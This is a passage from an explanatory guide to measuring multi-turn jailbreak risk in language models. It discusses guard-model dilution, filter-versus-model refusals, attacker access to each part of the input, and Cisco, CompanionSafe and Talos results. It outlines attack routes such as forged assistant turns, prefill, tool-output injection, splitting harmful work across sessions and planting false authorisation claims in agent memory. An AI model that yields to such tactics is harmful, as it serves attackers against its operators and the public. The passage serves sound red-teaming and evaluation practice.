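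A long history can also dilute the signal that a detector depends on. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe, which calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it answer "Sure" and compares that change with the one typical of harmful requests. They used the 537 MHJ attacks and 2,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81, while scoring all the user's messages together gave 0.74. The gap was wider in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the two methods gave 0.86 and 0.74 respectively.

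On Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the full history scored higher than single messages (0.59 versus 0.56), though neither score is much better than guessing. Dilution is therefore a risk to test for on each model, and a shorter window won't always help.

False alarms depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used to set the threshold. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of polished synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of WildChat conversations. A longer history can cause more false alarms, because a harmless but alarming message stays in the input for every later check. But it can also provide context that makes such a message look innocent. Both Qiu and Li's detector and Anthropic's exchange classifier blocked less of the harmless or ordinary traffic when they had more context.

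GradSafe did worst on 149 successful Crescendo attacks, which build on the target's own replies. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring single messages did no better than chance, and scoring the full history tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations (AUROC 0.32). The "full history" contained only the user's messages, so it left out the replies, where the harmful text in these attacks usually appears.

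*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a filter that keeps a compact record of risk, rather than rereading the whole conversation or ignoring earlier turns. The record includes how far the topic has drifted, what the replies have already disclosed and whether refusals are softening, and it is updated with each new turn. This should take less computation than rereading the full transcript, but later checks can't use any detail that the record omits.

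### Was it the model or the filter that refused?

When an attack on a product fails, the model may have refused or a filter may have stepped in. If the model gives a harmful reply to a share $c$ of attacks, and the filter blocks a share $b$ of those replies, the attack success rate for the whole product is

$$\text{ASR} = c(1 - b)$$

A model that complies with 40% of attacks has an ASR of 10% if a filter blocks three-quarters of its harmful replies, the same as an unfiltered model that complies with 10%. The filtered model's ASR rises to 40% if attackers get around the filter or ask about a subject it doesn't cover. Anthropic's classifiers in these tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, so a low ASR on those questions is weak evidence of how the same product handles fraud.

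Whether the model or a filter refuses matters for harmless requests too. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of chemistry questions from WildChat and that the filters blocked a further 3.4%. A user would have been refused about 7% of the time, and retraining the model to refuse less could have removed only about half of those refusals.

In a multi-turn test, an input filter can also change the conversation. If it blocks the third message of a script, the target never receives it, and the fourth may no longer make sense. A filter that checks the reply as it streams may stop the text only after the user has read something harmful. When testing on their stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may understate the attack success rate.

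An outside tester often can't tell whether the model or a filter refused a request, and should report the result for the product as a whole. A team with the operator's help can run the attacks with the filters off, pass the stored conversations through the filters, and then test the model and filters together. The last test is still necessary because a live attacker will change its next message after a filter blocks one.

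## Which conversations does a red-team test leave out?

Even a test of the whole product, with its filters on, covers only the conversations the testers thought of and had the access to send. Leaving out a kind of conversation matters if someone could have it with the deployed model. For example, a chatbot's users can't rewrite its chat template, so a red team testing it loses little by skipping template attacks.

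### Who can write each part of the conversation

The table shows who normally writes each part of the model's input in four settings. A hosted interface lets developers use a model that runs on a company's servers, and its customer is whoever runs the client software.

| Part of the input | Consumer chat product | Hosted interface | Open-weight model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | The company | The customer | Whoever runs the model | The operator, sometimes with the user's standing instructions |
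| User message | The user | The customer | Whoever runs the model | The user |
| Earlier assistant messages | The model | The model or the customer | Whoever runs the model | The model |
| Start of the reply | The model | The customer, if the model accepts prefill | Whoever runs the model | The model |
| Tool output | Websites and files that the product opens | The customer | Whoever runs the model | Websites, files and other programs |
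| Chat template | The company | The provider | Whoever runs the model | The operator or its provider |

Live attacks through user messages matter in all four settings. Forged assistant replies matter for hosted interfaces and downloaded models, but they threaten a consumer product only if its server turns typed markers into control tokens. Injections in tool output matter most for agents and for chat products that open web pages. Altered templates matter mainly for models that people run themselves.

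A red-team test leaves out attacks that use any part of a conversation that an attacker can write in a given deployment but the testers did not. If the testers wrote parts that no attacker in that deployment could write, attacks that use those parts may overstate the risk.

Suppose a red team tests the geography assistant on its public website by writing only user messages. Visitors can also upload files and have the assistant open web pages, so the test leaves out tool output. If the company also sells access to the assistant's model through a developer interface, customers there can write system messages, earlier assistant replies and tool output, and the test covers none of these. If the team instead forges assistant replies through the developer interface and reports the success rate as the website's, that rate includes attacks that website visitors can't make.

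Sometimes the interface makes a test impossible. Anthropic has withdrawn prefill from its newer models, so a team comparing Claude versions can't run its prefill cases on all of them. The team should mark the cases it can't run as impossible, because an entry of 0% would suggest that the model resisted the attack.

A tester of open-weight models can easily use less access than an attacker would have. Cisco tested eight such models in 2025. Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Cisco treated each one as a black box and that multi-turn attacks succeeded up to 92.78% of the time. Euronews' *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed* (2025) says the test used 499 conversations of five to ten exchanges each. Someone who downloads one of these models can also prefill its replies and change its template, so even a rate above 90% doesn't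 cover everything an attacker could try.

### How much can a one-turn test miss?

Suppose a team tries to get a model to produce 100 harmful behaviours, first with single messages and then with conversations of several turns. The one-turn test breaks 20 behaviours, the several-turn test breaks 24, and 14 of these are the same. The number of behaviours that at least one test breaks is

$$|S \cup M| = |S| + |M| - |S \cap M| = 20 + 24 - 14 = 30$$

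where $S$ and $M$ are the sets that the one-turn and several-turn tests break. The one-turn test misses 10 of the 30, or a third, and the several-turn test misses 6, or a fifth.

The two success rates, 20% and 24%, aren't enough to calculate what either test missed, because the overlap between the tests is unknown. The one-turn test would have missed 4 of 24 behaviours if all 20 of its behaviours were also among the other test's 24, and 24 of 44 if the tests had none in common.

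The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many breakable behaviours both tests missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Here the several-turn test broke 14 of the 20 behaviours that the one-turn test had already broken, or 70%. If it also finds 70% of all breakable behaviours, its 24 imply a total of

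$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 24}{14} \approx 34$$

so about four would remain undiscovered. This assumes that breaking a behaviour in one test makes it no more likely to break in the other. In practice some behaviours are probably easy to elicit in any format, which would make 34 an underestimate. The estimate also leaves out behaviours that only another kind of attack would reach, such as a forged history.

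Chance may explain why the one-turn test missed some of the ten behaviours, just as it may explain why some attacks appeared to work in only one format. The team can check by running the one-turn test again. If the second run elicits four of the ten, only the other six are left as possible evidence that several turns were necessary.

### What happens as conversations get longer

In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured failures at four conversation lengths in AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. They used 1,300 combinations of a user profile, a companion character and a scenario, with 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and tried to draw out a particular harmful behaviour. The target model received the character's description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to reply, but no information about what was being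 tested.

The researchers generated a new set of dialogues for each length and each of ten target models. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the target had shown the harmful behaviour. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the targets and the average for all ten.

| Target | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 3.50% | 5.09% | 5.39% |
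| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 6.98% | 8.21% | 8.12% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 10.30% | 14.78% | 18.45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 40.49% | 51.30% | 57.91% |
| Average of all ten | 9.80% | 19.71% | 25.08% | 28.14% |

MiniMax-M3 would have looked slightly safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash in a one-turn test, but over seven turns it failed more than twice as often. The average failure rate rose most between one and three turns, so a team that can do only a little extra testing would gain a lot from adding two turns.

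As with the DialTree attacker, part of the rise may come from the extra chances to fail and part from the accumulated conversation. Separating the two effects would have required comparing each seven-turn dialogue with seven fresh one-turn attempts.

Of the seven-turn dialogues that failed, only 16.42% had their first harmful reply at the first turn, and 15.92% had it at the sixth or seventh. On average, 28.14% of seven-turn dialogues failed, so about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues failed at the first turn, less than half the rate in the one-turn dialogues. The simulated user may have pressed harder when it had only one message. If so, cutting a seven-turn recording after its first turn would be a poor substitute for a one-turn test.

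The choice of simulated user made at least as much difference as the length. In a smaller comparison with three targets, 18.65% of dialogues failed when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and 5.13% failed when GPT-4o mini did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it had the highest overall failure rate. But when GPT-5.6 Luna was the target, a second copy of Luna playing the user found failures in 6.92% of dialogues, compared with 3.10% for Gemini. Those rates amount to about nine failures and four, so the difference could be chance. Still, the best attacker overall may not be the best one for every target.

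Coverage also depends on which harms a test includes. Averaged over the four lengths, GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 3.80% of all dialogues but in 27% of those about infidelity, in which a companion might profess love for someone else. This category accounts for about half of its failures, and a general list of harmful requests would probably omit it. Even seven turns are few for a companion that someone may talk to for months. The tested models also ran without the filters of a real product.

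### What Cisco's success rates cover

Cisco has also compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports results from 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

| Model | One turn | Several turns |
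|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most models failed more often over several turns than in one, but all three of Amazon's Nova models failed much less often. Conley and Chang conclude that one-turn results don't reliably predict multi-turn results, and the table supports this. The table doesn't isolate the effect of adding turns, because the attacks also differed in other ways. Conley and Chang don't report the overlap between the two tests, so readers can't work out how many weaknesses each test missed.

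The multi-turn rates are percentages of attacks, not conversations, and the average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If every conversation had contained that many, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% would be consistent with a successful attack in 11% to 54% of its conversations, depending on how the successes were distributed. Reading 11.16% as the share of conversations with a successful attack could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

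Each model faced only five multi-turn attacks in most categories of harm. A model that fails 45% of the time would still resist all five about 5% of the time, so a clean result in one category is weak evidence of safety. Conley and Chang warn against treating results from such small groups as stable estimates.

Average success rates also varied by attack strategy, from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play. For each of the five strategies, the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points, so the choice of model matters far more than the choice among these strategies.

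*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline's 88% success rate matches the highest figure in Cisco's May report, but that figure is for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. The highest multi-turn rates in the May report were 24.68% for OpenAI's models, 16.20% for Anthropic's and 73.35% for Google's. Conley and Chang caution that they tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so their rates don't describe the consumer chatbots.

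### Attacks that cross from one session to another

All these tests look for harm within a single conversation, but attackers don't always work within one. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt logs that attackers left behind while using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), it reported that some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files so that each piece looked harmless.

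The school's filter for academic papers would have the same problem. A student could ask for an outline in one chat, an introduction in a second and a conclusion in a third, then join the pieces. A guard model that read each full transcript would find only a modest request for help. Even if it judged each conversation correctly on its own, it could pass all three, because none of them contains the finished paper.

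A test case would need several linked sessions to cover this. The red team would carry the files from one session to the next, then judge the combined result as well as the separate replies. If the product keeps memories, the team would also have to decide whether to preserve them between sessions.

Talos found that some attackers had written claims of authorisation into memories and instruction files, which then influenced every later session. A test that starts each case with an empty memory leaves out this kind of attack. Because an agent's user can write to these files, the access table says that the user may contribute to the system message, although the software may put such instructions elsewhere in the message list.

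After a model refused an attacker's requests, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which carried them out. A test of a single model can't include that step, so it may correctly record a refusal even though the attacker still succeeds.

The logs are good evidence that attackers split tasks, but they don't show how often this works, because they came only from attackers who left traces and Talos doesn't report how many attempts with each method succeeded or failed. Many attackers used a simpler method and just claimed to own the system they were targeting. The model often accepted the claim, so a red team shouldn't replace its simple cases with elaborate ones.

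### What guidance and published tests disclose

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on October 20, 2026. The manual divides red-teaming into eight phases, from planning to fixing the weaknesses, and calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. In one phase, red teams test whether an attack can outlast a single chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, which is close to what Talos found.

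According to NeuralTrust, the draft's metrics include the attack success rate, the false positive rate and pass@k. Pass@k normally means the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, so a tester who reports it has to state the number of attempts. The metric doesn't limit the length of each attempt, so the tester should also report the number of turns.

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends trying to override the system prompt both through user messages and through retrieved documents and tool output. These two routes correspond to two rows of the access table. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has a separate step for testing the entire system, followed by one for keeping records.

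Model developers describe their own tests in system cards, also called model cards. Conley and Chang think the benchmarks that inform these cards are too often limited to one turn. Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about half, but according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, none of the public benchmarks or model cards they reviewed reported such an effect of settings. They welcome Anthropic's public Risk Reports but note that these focus on catastrophic capabilities and give less detail on how safety varies with the number of turns and the attack strategy. Their criticism dates from May 2026 and may not apply to every card published since.

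Conley and Chang want developers to publish a success rate for each attack strategy with every release. They also propose a manual review whenever a model's one-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, which was true of eight of their 15 models. This rule would miss the invented example, where the rates differ by only four points but the one-turn test misses a third of the known weaknesses.

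Testers also report their effort in units that are hard to compare. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It obtained feasible attack plans from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Twelve hours could include one long conversation or hundreds of restarts, so the result can't be compared with a success rate measured over five-turn conversations.

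Published results can also cover less than the testers recommend. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise red teams to score whole conversations and to test the model as a coding agent. Their published figures come from 1,849 single-turn prompts. Of the six models tested, an open-weight model gave harmful answers most often, at 44% of the time, and every closed model stayed under 16%. Those figures help compare how models answer direct requests, but a buyer who plans to deploy a coding agent would also need the results of the agent tests.

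### What a report needs to state

Outsiders can judge what a test covered only if its report describes the deployment, the attackers and the counting method as well as the success rate. The examples below are for an invented test of the geography assistant.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Public website, model version and date of the test |
| Parts the testers wrote | User messages only |
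| System prompt, settings and filters | The product's own prompt, reasoning on, filters on |
| Length and memory | One turn, then up to five turns, with an empty memory each time |
| Budget | Three conversations per behaviour, no edited messages, 40 hours of work |
| Source of the attacks | Two human testers, with no cases chosen for breaking other models |
| Success rule | At least one harmful reply in any conversation, confirmed by two people |
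| Results | Of 100 behaviours, 20 broken in one turn, 24 in several and 14 in both |
| Impossible to test | Prefill and altered templates |
| Possible but not tested | Uploaded files, web pages and work split across sessions |

A team should decide what to cover before it begins testing, because otherwise it may define the scope as whatever it had time to finish. A team testing an agent could start from OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, which lists threats that go beyond single-turn tests, such as unauthorised tool use and poisoned memory. If the geography team planned to test uploaded files but ran out of time, its findings should mention the omission, since visitors to the website can still upload files.
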